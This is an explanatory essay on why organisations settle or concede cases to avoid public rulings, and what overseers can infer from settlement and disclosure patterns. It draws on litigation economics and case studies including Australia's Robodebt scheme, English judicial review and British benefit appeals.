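Close cases are the most likely to go to trial, because the parties tend to disagree most about the claimant's chances in them. Klerman and Lee illustrate this in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* with two parties whose estimates differ by one standard deviation. If the claimant's estimate puts her case exactly on the standard, she thinks she has a 50% chance of winning and the defendant thinks she has a 16% chance, a gap of 34 percentage points. If her estimate is two standard deviations on the losing side, the gap is only about 2 points. If a trial costs more than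 a settlement by 20% of the amount at stake, the first case goes to trial and the second settles.

As both sides get better at predicting the result, only the closest cases remain in dispute, and claimants win about half of them. This would be true however careful the agency is and however strict the legal standard is. Priest and Klein concluded that researchers could learn nothing about the law from the share of cases that claimants win.

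Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, later proved that the win rate approaches 50% under a wide range of assumptions if the two sides have equal stakes. However, the result holds in the limit where almost every case settles. Priest and Klein thought American litigation was close to that limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial. As Shavell points out in the 2026 article, many of the others are dropped or dismissed rather than settled. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* puts the settlement rate at about two-thirds in America and often 20% or less elsewhere.

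The theory also assumes that the parties are equally good at judging the case, which is doubtful when one of them owns the software and the logs. Suppose the defendant knows whether it is at fault and the claimant makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Defendants who expect to lose accept it, and those who expect to win go to trial, so claimants win a smaller share of trials than they would if every case were tried. Waldfogel explains in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* that, as fewer cases go to trial in such models, the win rate tends towards 0% or 100%, depending on which side is better informed.

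*Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell, 1996) shows that, in a simple and widely used model of litigation, claimants can win any percentage of trials, whatever percentage of the settled cases they would have won. In the extreme case, if the invented agency recognised and conceded every good complaint, claimants would lose every decided case, although all 100 who settled would have won.

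In practice, selection does not always favour the same side. Klerman and Lee describe two unusually direct tests:

- Studdert and Mello asked experts to review American medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% of the others.
- Klerman studied private criminal prosecutions in thirteenth-century England. Judges had begun to take jury verdicts even where the parties had settled, so it was possible to compare the two groups. The juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones.

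Strong cases were more likely to settle in the first study and weak ones in the second. A third study, of contingent-fee cases in New York City, found almost no difference between the value of settlements and the expected value of trials. An overseer therefore should not assume that settled cases are the damaging ones. At the malpractice rates, the invented forum would receive 10 good cases and 207 bad ones, so about 5% of its cases would be good instead of 10%. That distortion is serious, but far milder than at c = 0.95.

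Because selection is usually partial, win rates may still contain some information. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, found that claimants' win rates rise when the law becomes sufficiently more favourable to them, under a wide range of plausible assumptions. They expected the effect to be large enough to detect in reasonably sized samples. The one direct test they knew of when they reviewed the field supports them. Siegelman and Donohue expected workers to bring weaker discrimination claims during recessions, when new jobs are hard to find, and the win rate did fall. But Lee and Klerman note that, in theory, a change in the law that favours claimants can lower their win rate if both sides predict results very accurately.

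An overseer can probably learn more from changes over time than from the level. If the faulty rule began to affect twice as many people, the invented agency might receive 200 good complaints. At c = 0.95, the forum would expect 10 good cases instead of 5, although a change that small could also be chance. If the agency raised c to 0.975 at the same time, the forum would again expect 5. A stable win rate is reassuring only if the overseer knows that the agency's settlement policy has also been stable.

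Claimants' win rate may also be low just because the defendant has more at stake, as repeat players often do. Priest and Klein predicted that the side with more to lose would win more than half the trials, but the evidence for this is weak. One study found that claimants' win rates were 3.8 percentage points lower where defendants had higher stakes, but the result was borderline significant.

### When should an overseer treat silence as bad news?

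An overseer can also draw conclusions from what the party chooses not to show it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxed apples who may say nothing about how many apples are in a box but may not lie. Buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty.

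The same reasoning applies to error rates. Suppose five companies have measured theirs and found 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Each can prove its figure at no cost and wants the regulator to think its rate is low. If the regulator treated silent companies as average, at 5%, those with rates of 1% and 3% would publish. The average for the remaining three would then be 7%, so the company at 5% would publish as well. That would leave two companies with an average of 8%, so the one at 7% would publish. Only the company at 9% would have no reason to publish, and the regulator could infer its rate from its silence.

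In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of information about a product, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the pieces. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, an overseer who has time to read only ten files and lets the company choose them should assume that the unread files are no better than the worst of the ten.

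The argument depends on the overseer knowing that the evidence exists. Milgrom acknowledged his buyer could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggested that a better model might drop this assumption. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information whose release would not harm their company's future earnings. One explanation from this line of work is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

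Suppose that each of the five error rates is equally likely, but only half of companies have measured theirs. Companies that have not measured have to stay silent, and their average rate is 5%. Companies that know their rate is 7% or 9% can stay silent among them, which raises the average for all silent companies to about 5.9%. A company that knows its rate is 5% still gains by publishing, but those at 7% and 9% look better if they stay silent, because an overseer would judge them by that average.

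| Share of companies that have measured their error rate | Who withholds the figure | What a regulator should assume about a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Only companies at 9% | 9% |
| 90% | Only companies at 9% | 7.6% |
| 50% | Companies at 7% and 9% | 5.9% |

A company that expects bad results may therefore do better not to measure at all. If a regulator required every company to measure its error rate, a company's silence would become much more informative, even if publishing the rate remained optional.

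A company may also have an innocent reason to withhold information, such as concern about trade secrets or, by YouTube's account, privacy. The models of Grossman and Milgrom assume that disclosure has no such drawbacks. Appeals Centre Europe applies a rule similar to extreme skepticism when it decides by default against platforms that send nothing. But the platform loses only that one case, which it may be willing to accept.

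Outside information can make it more damaging for a party to stay silent. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn bad news independently. If managers respond with information showing that things are not as bad as feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, a company with a 9% error rate might publish its figure after a newspaper estimates 15%.

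Real overseers may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report a simple experiment in which some people held private information and others had to act on what the first group disclosed. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. A regulator seldom gets such feedback, because it rarely learns what a silent company was hiding.

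### When is a high concession rate a warning?

A concession is more informative than silence, because it shows at least that the agency preferred not to defend a decision. In the invented example, an overseer who knew about the 95 concessions could add them to the 5 good cases at the forum and recover the true figure of 100 in 1,000. This would work only if every complaint the agency conceded was good. An agency that paid small claims to save the cost of a hearing would look worse than it was.

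A high concession rate is weak evidence of a hidden fault. Suppose 20 of 100 agencies have a systemic fault, and 15 of those concede an unusually high share of complaints. Of the 80 sound agencies, 12 do the same, perhaps to spare people a hearing. An agency with a high rate then has about a 56% chance (15 in 27) of having a fault, compared with 20% for agencies in general. That would justify an audit but not a finding against the agency.

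Comparisons within one organisation are more useful, because its general attitude to settlement is roughly the same across its cases. For example, the British department was more than twice as likely to reverse its decision before the hearing in appeals about reviews of existing disability awards as in appeals about initial decisions. There could be a problem with how the department reviews awards, or claimants in those cases may produce new evidence more often. A general wish to spare claimants a hearing would not obviously explain the difference.

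The most suspicious pattern would be a much higher concession rate when claimants asked about a particular rule. The invented agency concedes 9.5% of complaints overall. If 40 people asked how the software had calculated their scores, an overseer would expect about four concessions, and 20 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The overseer would still have to check whether those people had stronger cases or better advisers.

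The best test may be whether similar complaints recur next year. If the agency learns from its concessions and removes the rule, valid complaints of that kind should largely disappear. If it concedes about 95 of them every year, it is either failing to learn or choosing to keep the rule and concede the complaints. An overseer could notice this without knowing the agency's motives, but would need a record of what each conceded complaint was about.

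## How did Robodebt continue after hundreds of tribunal decisions against it?

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used an automated system between 2015 and 2019 to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Tribunal members found year after year that the system's method could not prove a debt. The government accepted the result in those cases but kept using the method on everyone else.

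A Federal Court judge estimated that the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*).

Two departments shared responsibility. The Department of Human Services, which later became Services Australia, paid benefits and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law.

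The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a summary of her report. Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme, and she was confident that there were other such deaths.

### How averaging produced debts

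Benefits depended on how much a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave a total for a much longer period. Robodebt spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This method, called income averaging, works for someone with a steady wage but can produce large errors for a casual worker.

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (these figures are invented). A man earns $1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights and claims no benefit. For the other 16 fortnights of the year he has no work, correctly reports no earnings, and receives the full benefit. His tax record shows $13,000 for the year, an average of $500 a fortnight.

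| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the 16 fortnights on benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due for those fortnights | 16 × $600 = $9,600 | 16 × $400 = $6,400 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $3,200 |
| Demand, including the scheme's 10% "recovery fee" | $0 | $3,520 |

He owes nothing, but his tax record would look the same if he had earned $500 every fortnight and hidden it. To tell the difference, somebody has to look at his payslips or ask his employer.

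Government staff used to make such checks on the files with the largest discrepancies. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that Robodebt left the checking to benefit recipients. The department assumed that recipients owed the money if they did not reply or if their explanation did not satisfy it.

About 60% of the people in the 2015 pilot did not respond, according to the official summary. The department had already found in 2014 that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Students were especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as the Royal Commission's expert on welfare policy pointed out in Austaxpolicy.

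Staff could lawfully use averaging if other evidence showed that a person's income had been regular. But in December 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that the proposed scheme did not fit the legislation, which required the department to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight. The government went ahead without changing the law.

### What happened when people won

People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. At the first tier, a tribunal member heard the case in private with only the applicant present, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask the second tier to decide the case afresh. Both sides had to attend the second hearing, and the tribunal usually published the result. An applicant who had won had no reason to appeal, so a ruling against the department stayed private unless the department appealed.

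Kyrou reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 first-tier decisions from 2016 to 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. Some of the 431 held that averaged debts were unlawful, while others found only that the department had not shown its calculation to be accurate. The count covers more than two years after the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Even so, the 431 decisions amount to only about one for every 1,000 people who received an unlawful demand.

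The department used the split to argue that tribunal members disagreed about averaging, but the two groups of decisions do not deserve equal weight. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports Holmes's finding that the 114 decisions had not considered the laws and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful. The people who lost those cases could have appealed to the second tier and perhaps obtained a public ruling, but they could not see the decisions that would have shown them an appeal was worth trying.

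Terry Carney, a law professor who sat at the tribunal's first tier, gave the department an unusually good opportunity to defend averaging. Before deciding a case on 8 March 2017, he used a statutory power to make the department answer specific questions of law, and he invited it to the hearing. Kyrou recounts that the department did not attend. Its written submissions ignored two of Carney's questions and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt.

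Carney told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. A department lawyer reviewed his ruling and found no grounds for appeal. According to the official summary, the official in charge of appeals later accepted that this amounted to an admission that the ruling was correct. But in later cases the department did not tell the tribunal about the ruling. The Royal Commission found that this breached the department's duty to act as a "model litigant", which includes helping the tribunal reach the right decision.

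Carney ruled against averaging four more times that year. In September 2017, he learned that his appointment would end. Holmes did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

The clearest evidence of a wish to avoid a public ruling dates from May 2018. Kyrou quotes a recommendation not to challenge another adverse decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. Social Services discontinued an appeal in that case, and the department did not take any other adverse decision to the second tier.

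Galanter predicted that repeat players would settle cases they expected to produce an unfavourable rule. The department did not need to settle, because it could lose in private, accept the result for that one person and carry on with Robodebt. This cost far less than paying for each applicant's silence.

Delay mattered because about four-fifths of the scheme's reviews of people's past income began around the time of Carney's first ruling or later. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. Not all of the reviews led to debts. In the version of the scheme that began in 2017, about 48% of the people who received a first letter owed nothing, even by the department's reckoning.

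After leaving the tribunal, Carney could argue in public. His April 2018 article helped persuade officials at Social Services to ask a law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In August, the firm advised in a draft that averaging as the scheme used it was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

A new law now requires the tribunal's successor to publish significant decisions and to tell ministers about systemic problems.

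### Two lawsuits and two concessions

A loss in the Federal Court would have been harder to keep quiet than a loss in the tribunal. Madeleine Masterton sued there on 4 February 2019. Five days later, the department recalculated her debt. It then dropped the debt, so a ruling would no longer have affected what she owed. The Royal Commission called the government's conduct disingenuous and concluded that its strategy was to avoid a decision on whether averaging was lawful.

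Masterton's lawsuit still forced the department to find out how strong its legal position was. According to the official summary, the government's solicitors advised in a draft on 27 March that she had good prospects of winning the argument about averaging. They recommended seeking a senior opinion, possibly from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. The department took five months to prepare and send the request. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September and confirmed that averaging did not comply with the law in important respects. The responsible minister did not learn of it until 29 October.

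Deanna Amato had sued in June. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) reports that the department had claimed she owed $2,754, sent its letters to an old address, added a penalty fee and seized her tax refund. In September it reduced the debt to $1.48, but she continued with the case, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A barrister advised the government in October that it had no properly arguable defence.

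On 19 November, the minister announced that the department would stop creating debts based on averaging alone. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government wrote to the court the following Monday, about a week before Amato's hearing, to concede that her debt and the 10% fee were unlawful. Two days later, the court made orders both sides had agreed to. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) announced that the government had conceded the averaging point as well as the debt. The court also published a note explaining why the evidence could not support the debt.

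The government's concession in Masterton changed one person's file and gave no public reason that other people could use. When it conceded in Amato, it put on public record a defect that would affect any debt calculated in the same way. It probably conceded more the second time because it had less to protect. In February, avoiding a ruling could preserve the whole scheme. By late November, the Solicitor-General had advised against averaging and the minister had already announced the change, so a defeat in court would have done the government much less further damage.

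Amato's consent orders cannot have caused the government to abandon averaging, because it had announced that decision eight days earlier. Both lawsuits put pressure on the government, and Masterton's may have mattered at least as much as Amato's because it led to the legal advice. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

A third case, a class action, began on the day of the minister's announcement. The parties settled in 2020 without a trial, and the court approved the settlement in 2021. Two members of the class sought permission to appeal in 2024, arguing that the settlement did not compensate people adequately, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). By then, the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence about what ministers and officials knew. In June 2026, Beach (2026) set aside the original settlement in light of that evidence and approved a new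 one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. None of the three cases produced a ruling on averaging after a contested trial.

### What the departments kept from the Ombudsman

In January 2017, amid heavy public criticism of Robodebt, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an own-motion investigation. Social Services had the 2014 legal advice against averaging, but its officials did not mention it when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January.

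They then asked for another opinion from one of the lawyers who had written that advice. This time she advised that the department could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure from an official had influenced it.

On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis for averaging. According to the official summary, an official drafted a reply with both pieces of advice attached, but Social Services removed the earlier one before replying. But Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman a 2015 ministerial briefing that mentioned a need to change the law. The Ombudsman's staff asked about it, and on 1 March Social Services sent the office both pieces of advice.

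Social Services also told the Ombudsman's office that Human Services had adjusted its plans in response to the earlier concerns, which was false. The Ombudsman therefore saw the 2014 advice along with a false reason to disregard it. Social Services withheld the instructions on which the lawyers had based that advice, which would have shown that the lawyers had been considering essentially the same scheme.

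Human Services also had weak legal advice that it did not give the Ombudsman. The head of Social Services then assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme met legislative requirements, without checking what advice his department held. The Ombudsman relied heavily on his letter and published it with the investigation report in April 2017. Both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme, and officials told a later minister that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to calculate debts accurately.

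The Royal Commission also blamed the Ombudsman's office, which had powers to compel answers and documents but did not use them even when the departments' information was obviously incomplete. The office did not obtain independent legal advice or refer the legal question to the tribunal. Because the first-tier decisions were private, it also seems not to have known about them, so a second overseer lacked this evidence that the scheme was unlawful.

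In February 2019, the Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on the scheme's legality. Renée Leon, who by then ran Human Services, objected that the section might prejudice Masterton's case, even though her department was trying to prevent the court from ruling on it. She also wrote that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section. Two weeks later, Leon received the draft advice that Masterton had good prospects, but she did not correct her statement before the report came out.

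### Concealment or disorganisation?

Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch at Human Services, had not read Carney's March 2017 ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports her explanation to the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

Her figures come to about 33 decisions per employee per year, which may have been manageable, although her staff had other work. Nobody needed to read all 13,000 to find the problem. A department lawyer had already examined Carney's ruling to decide whether to appeal. Bundy's branch had also compiled summaries of tribunal cases about the scheme, which she sent to the department's chief counsel in April and May 2017. The second set included Carney's ruling and a note that there were no grounds to appeal.

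There is also good evidence of disorganisation. According to the official summary, neither department had a system for working out what tribunal decisions meant for other cases. They often failed to share legal advice, and officials left important advice in draft. In March 2018, Leon asked her chief counsel about one of Carney's later rulings: "Did we make an error?" She seems to have wanted an answer. The chief counsel said no, and Leon, who was new to the job, accepted this.

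However, disorganisation does not explain the May 2018 recommendation, whose author understood what publicity would do to the scheme, or the false account that Social Services gave the Ombudsman. Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

That body at first decided to take no action. It reconsidered after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March 2026 after private hearings with 39 witnesses, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six:

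- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.
- Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

It referred neither of them for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They were Catherine Halbert of Social Services; Annette Musolino, the chief counsel at Human Services; Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services until 2017; and Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

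The two inquiries asked different questions, so a finding that someone was not corrupt does not mean they handled the scheme well. But it weakens the case for a wide conspiracy. For example, the Royal Commission had concluded that Campbell stopped the consultancy PwC from completing a critical report on the scheme. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission required PwC to produce any record of such an instruction, PwC supplied eight documents, none of which recorded one.

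The evidence best fits a mix of deliberate deception by a few people and a much more common reluctance to ask questions. Many officials had reason to think the scheme might be unlawful, and some tried to raise the alarm. Those who preferred not to know rarely had to hide anything, because the tribunal's first tier kept its decisions private and the department could comply with each one without explaining what it meant for anyone else.

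## How often do organisations settle to avoid a ruling?

The Royal Commission had the power to compel documents and testimony, so it could establish why officials avoided a public ruling on Robodebt. Few settlements get that kind of scrutiny. Researchers usually know only how many cases ended without a ruling, and have to infer the reasons.

Suppose three agencies each settle 80 of every 100 appeals. The first wants to avoid a ruling against its rules. The second keeps receiving medical reports that claimants did not have when they applied. The third makes careless decisions and corrects them once a lawyer reads the file. The settlement rate alone does not show which reason applies, and a real agency could have all three.

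Four signs might help to tell these agencies apart, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it suggests avoidance | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Settling just before a hearing or judgment | The organisation held out in case the claimant gave up, then escaped the ruling | A lawyer read the file properly for the first time that week |
| Offering more than the claim is worth | The extra money must buy something besides the end of this claim | Saving legal costs or ending bad publicity |
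| Settling strong claims that challenge a rule, and fighting weak ones | The organisation expects to lose the first kind and win the second | Most litigants prefer to settle claims they expect to lose |
| Keeping the same practice afterwards | The settlement protected the practice | Nobody told the staff who run it, or the case turned on unusual facts |

Selective settlement would be the most informative of these if researchers could compare claims of similar strength. An organisation that only wants to save money should settle strong claims at a similar rate whether they challenge a rule or depend on one person's circumstances. If it settled 95% of the strong claims about a rule and 60% of the other strong claims, saving money would be a less convincing explanation. But researchers would need the files of settled cases to make that comparison, and outsiders rarely see them.

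An organisation's attitude to test cases is also evidence of whether it avoids rulings. Since the mid-1990s, the Australian Taxation Office has helped pay its opponents' legal costs in cases that could clarify uncertain points of tax law, and it keeps a public register of these cases. It chooses which cases to fund, so it could still avoid particular questions, but it does not seem to avoid rulings in general. Officers at all four agencies the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated said they rarely started test cases.

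### Australian agencies that did not record their reasons

Those four agencies accounted for about 96% of the cases lodged with Australia's general merits review tribunal between July 2023 and May 2024. The Ombudsman's report gives several measures of how many of their cases ended early.

| Type of case | How cases ended |
|---|---|
| Disability insurance, all applications | 98% without a Tribunal decision |
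| Disability insurance, disputes about a person's support plan | About 74% by settlement |
| Workers' compensation | About 75% by settlement |
| Welfare, second review | Up to 81% by settlement |

The 98% figure includes applications that people withdrew, so it is not a settlement rate. A withdrawal can mean that the agency was right. Some citizenship applicants, for example, dropped their cases after the Department of Home Affairs explained its reasons more fully at a conference before the hearing.

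The Ombudsman accepted the disability insurance agency's argument that new evidence could prompt it to reconsider. But the Ombudsman said other explanations were possible. The original decision might have been poor, the internal review might not have been rigorous enough, or the agency might not have made clear what evidence people needed. Some people had gone to the Tribunal just to fix errors that internal review had left in place.

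The Department of Social Services said that second reviews of welfare cases often settled because the agency took part in them, whereas it was not represented at first reviews. Its advocates could tell applicants what was wrong with their cases, and the Tribunal often arranged for applicants to speak to a legal aid lawyer. The Ombudsman suggested that the agency might also be more willing to negotiate by then, perhaps by recovering only part of a debt.

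This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the agency settled to avoid rulings. Robodebt showed that the agency risked a public ruling only at the second tier, so it had more reason to settle there. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to check whether cases about a general rule settled more often than cases about one person's facts.

The Ombudsman could not do this, because the agencies had generally not recorded their reasons and the investigation did not include interviews with applicants or a review of their applications.

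The agencies did keep track of some cases that might affect their rules. Comcare, which runs the workers' compensation scheme, produces a quarterly report on cases that could change how tribunals interpret its legislation, and the Ombudsman treated the report as good practice. An organisation would need a list like this to settle strategically, but it would also need one to prepare its test cases well.

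Performance targets give agency managers another reason to settle, whether or not a case threatens a rule. Comcare set targets for finishing cases within 12 months and for the share of litigation with a successful outcome. Its open cases fell from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in mid-2023. The disability insurance agency aimed to resolve 80% of cases within nine months and to spend less on lawyers.

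A target for successful outcomes could lead staff to settle the cases they expect to lose, depending on how the agency counts settlements. The Tribunal would then hear the same cases as if staff were settling to avoid precedent, even if nobody had precedent in mind.

### Judicial reviews in England and Wales

Precedent matters more in judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Bondy and Sunkin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Judicial Review Litigation*, followed 1,449 claims in the Administrative Court, the part of the High Court that hears most of these challenges in England and Wales. Claimants need a judge's permission to proceed, and they withdrew 34% of the claims before a judge had considered it. Of the 320 claims that received permission and had a known outcome, claimants withdrew 56% before the final hearing.

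Many disputes ended even earlier, before a case began. Claimants' solicitors normally send a warning letter first, and 56 solicitors estimated that they had sent 2,122 in the previous year. Of these, 807 (38%) led to court proceedings. Bondy and Sunkin's impression was that public bodies gave way in most of the other disputes.

Claimants usually benefited when cases settled. Bondy and Sunkin interviewed solicitors about 54 claims that had ended before the permission stage:

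- In 25, the public body provided the service or benefit in dispute, such as a school place or a drug.
- In 21, it agreed to reconsider its decision or to make one it had been putting off. This was generally all a court could have ordered, although some claimants then received another unfavourable decision.
- In 8, the claimant gained nothing directly, sometimes because the claim was weak or had come too early.

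Public bodies most often settled because they recognised that the claim had legal merit. This is good evidence that settlements corrected mistakes, but it does not rule out avoidance, because a public body that wants to avoid an adverse ruling will also settle when its lawyers say it will lose. The interviews show what the lawyers thought of the claims, but provide less evidence about whether anyone was relieved to escape a judgment.

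Late settlement looks less suspicious because officials often handled a dispute without consulting their own lawyers until the claimant had gone to court, and the lawyers then advised them to concede. In one case, a prisoner's solicitor wrote 13 letters over seven months without getting a reply. The government's solicitor, who became involved only after proceedings had started, thought that the delay was unjustified and that the case had to settle.

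Settlement rates before the permission stage also varied greatly by subject, from 62% for homelessness and 61% for asylum support to 19% for planning and 5% for claims against the police. Bondy and Sunkin thought planning cases rarely settled early because the body that had made the decision often had no power to change it without a court. In police cases, claimants were more likely to have no lawyer, which probably made negotiation harder. These differences suggest that an overseen party's ability to end a case depends partly on its legal powers and on whether the claimant has a lawyer.

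In one homelessness case, the claimant's solicitor thought councils might settle because they expected to lose, or because they feared that "a precedent will be set for further such applications". The council's solicitor said it settled because fighting on would have achieved little. A judge had already ordered the council to house the claimant temporarily, and the council would probably have made its final decision on her application before the court could hear the case. A solicitor for another council said that it cost £2,000 just to ask a judge to lift such an order.

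A prisoner's case is better evidence that settlement can protect a rule. He challenged a refusal to let him take accumulated visits at a high-security prison, and also argued that the policy behind the refusal was unlawful. The government's lawyers offered him the visits at a different prison, which ended the case and left the policy unchanged. His solicitor did not think this was the best deal for him, but she had to report the offer to the body funding his case, which might then have stopped paying. So even a claimant who wanted a ruling on the policy could have found such an offer hard to refuse.

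Settlements sometimes changed a policy too. In a dispute about a child's name on an "at risk" register, a local authority's lawyers wanted to concede, but the department in charge insisted on fighting. After a judge gave permission for the claim to proceed and commented on the issues, the authority agreed to change its policy and pay £1,000 in damages. This was more than the claimant could have won in court.

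One city council met regularly with a group of claimants' lawyers, who raised recurring problems. The council reorganised some departments so that staff would stop turning away people who needed help. Like the council, the lawyers were repeat players, so they could recognise a pattern and press the council to deal with it without a ruling.

Bondy and Sunkin concluded that fears about settlement harming individual claimants were unfounded. Their evidence supports this for claimants with solicitors, but it does not show how often the public lost a useful ruling. The solicitors were also describing their own cases, and a public body's lawyer has little reason to tell a researcher that the client wanted to keep an unlawful policy out of court.

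Final hearings fell from 1,414 in 2000 to 296 in 2006, although the number of claims rose by about half. Settlement was only part of the reason. Judges also granted permission less often, in 22% of the cases they considered in 2006 compared with 43% in 2000.

### Benefit appeals that end before a hearing

British disability benefit appeals provide larger and more recent figures. The Department for Work and Pensions reversed its decision before the hearing in 19% of appeals against initial decisions and 45% of appeals against award reviews, slightly below the 21% and 48% it reported for April 2020 to March 2025.

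This small fall may not mean that the department has become less willing to concede, because the percentages are shares of all appeals lodged and some recent appeals may still end in a reversal. According to Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years*, the number of people waiting for a PIP appeal almost quadrupled over four years. From 2013 to 2022, the DWP reversed 15% of the initial decisions that people appealed.

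The department does not concede every appeal it would lose. Between 2021 and 2025, claimants appealed about 7% of all initial decisions, and tribunals overturned about 3% of all initial decisions. Claimants therefore won roughly 43% of appeals at a hearing, and the department conceded another 19% before a hearing. Of the appeals that claimants won or the department conceded, about three in ten were concessions, far fewer than the 95% or more that an agency might need to concede to hide a common fault.

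For award reviews, concessions made up at least 45% of the appeals that ended in the claimant's favour, because the department conceded 45% of all appeals and claimants could not have won more than the remaining 55%. Tribunals may therefore see a smaller share of the errors in reviews than of those in initial decisions.

Claimants also win most of the cases that tribunals hear. Benefits and Work reports a 63% success rate for PIP between July and September 2025. If the department were keeping nearly all the strong cases away from tribunals, claimants would probably win far fewer of the rest. It could still be conceding a small group of cases that would reveal a particular fault, and these totals would not show it.

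Fear of precedent is a poor explanation for most of these reversals, because first-tier tribunals do not set precedents. More likely reasons are saving staff time, responding to new evidence and correcting poor decisions.

Officials at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) rang people who had appealed benefit decisions and offered them a higher award, often less than the law entitled them to, if they dropped the appeal. The Guardian's *DWP policy of cold-calling disabled people over benefit claims to end* reports that scores of people received "decide right now" offers. An official told one claimant, K, that "tribunals are not very nice to go to", and nobody rang her mother, who handled her finances.

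A department mainly worried about a ruling could have offered these people everything they were owed. Low offers suggest that it wanted to save money, clear appeals quickly, or both. The low offers could also have left mistakes in place, since no tribunal examined the case of someone who accepted too little and did not appeal again.

K's High Court claim was different, because a judgment could have affected how the department treated every appellant. The department gave way only the day before the hearing, which is consistent with wanting to avoid a ruling. But according to the Public Law Project, K did not stand to receive a payout and had sued to spare other people the same experience, so the department could not end her case just by paying her.

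The department had to agree to change its policy, the Law Gazette reported. Officials often ignored the new guidance in the cases Whittaker and Sechi examined, so the department may have made a promise it did not intend to keep, or may have failed to get thousands of staff to change how they worked.

### Employers in court and in arbitration

Catherine Albiston's *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999) is the best-known study of how settlement affects the law. She analysed American judges' opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a 1993 law that lets many employees take unpaid leave to care for a baby, a sick relative or themselves. Because the Act was new, early opinions could influence how later judges interpreted it.

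Albiston's argument depends on when judges write opinions. An employer can ask a judge to end a case before trial by arguing that the employee has no valid claim or not enough evidence. If the employer wins, the judge's opinion explains why the employee had no right to a remedy. If the employee survives this stage, her case becomes more valuable and the employer has more reason to settle. If they settle, she may get her job back or compensation, but no judge will write an opinion explaining why she deserved it.

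Over many cases, the opinions come to describe employees who lost. Albiston called this the paradox of "losing by winning". Employees who succeed in using the law disappear from the record that later judges rely on, so the published law can favour employers even if many employees get what they want.

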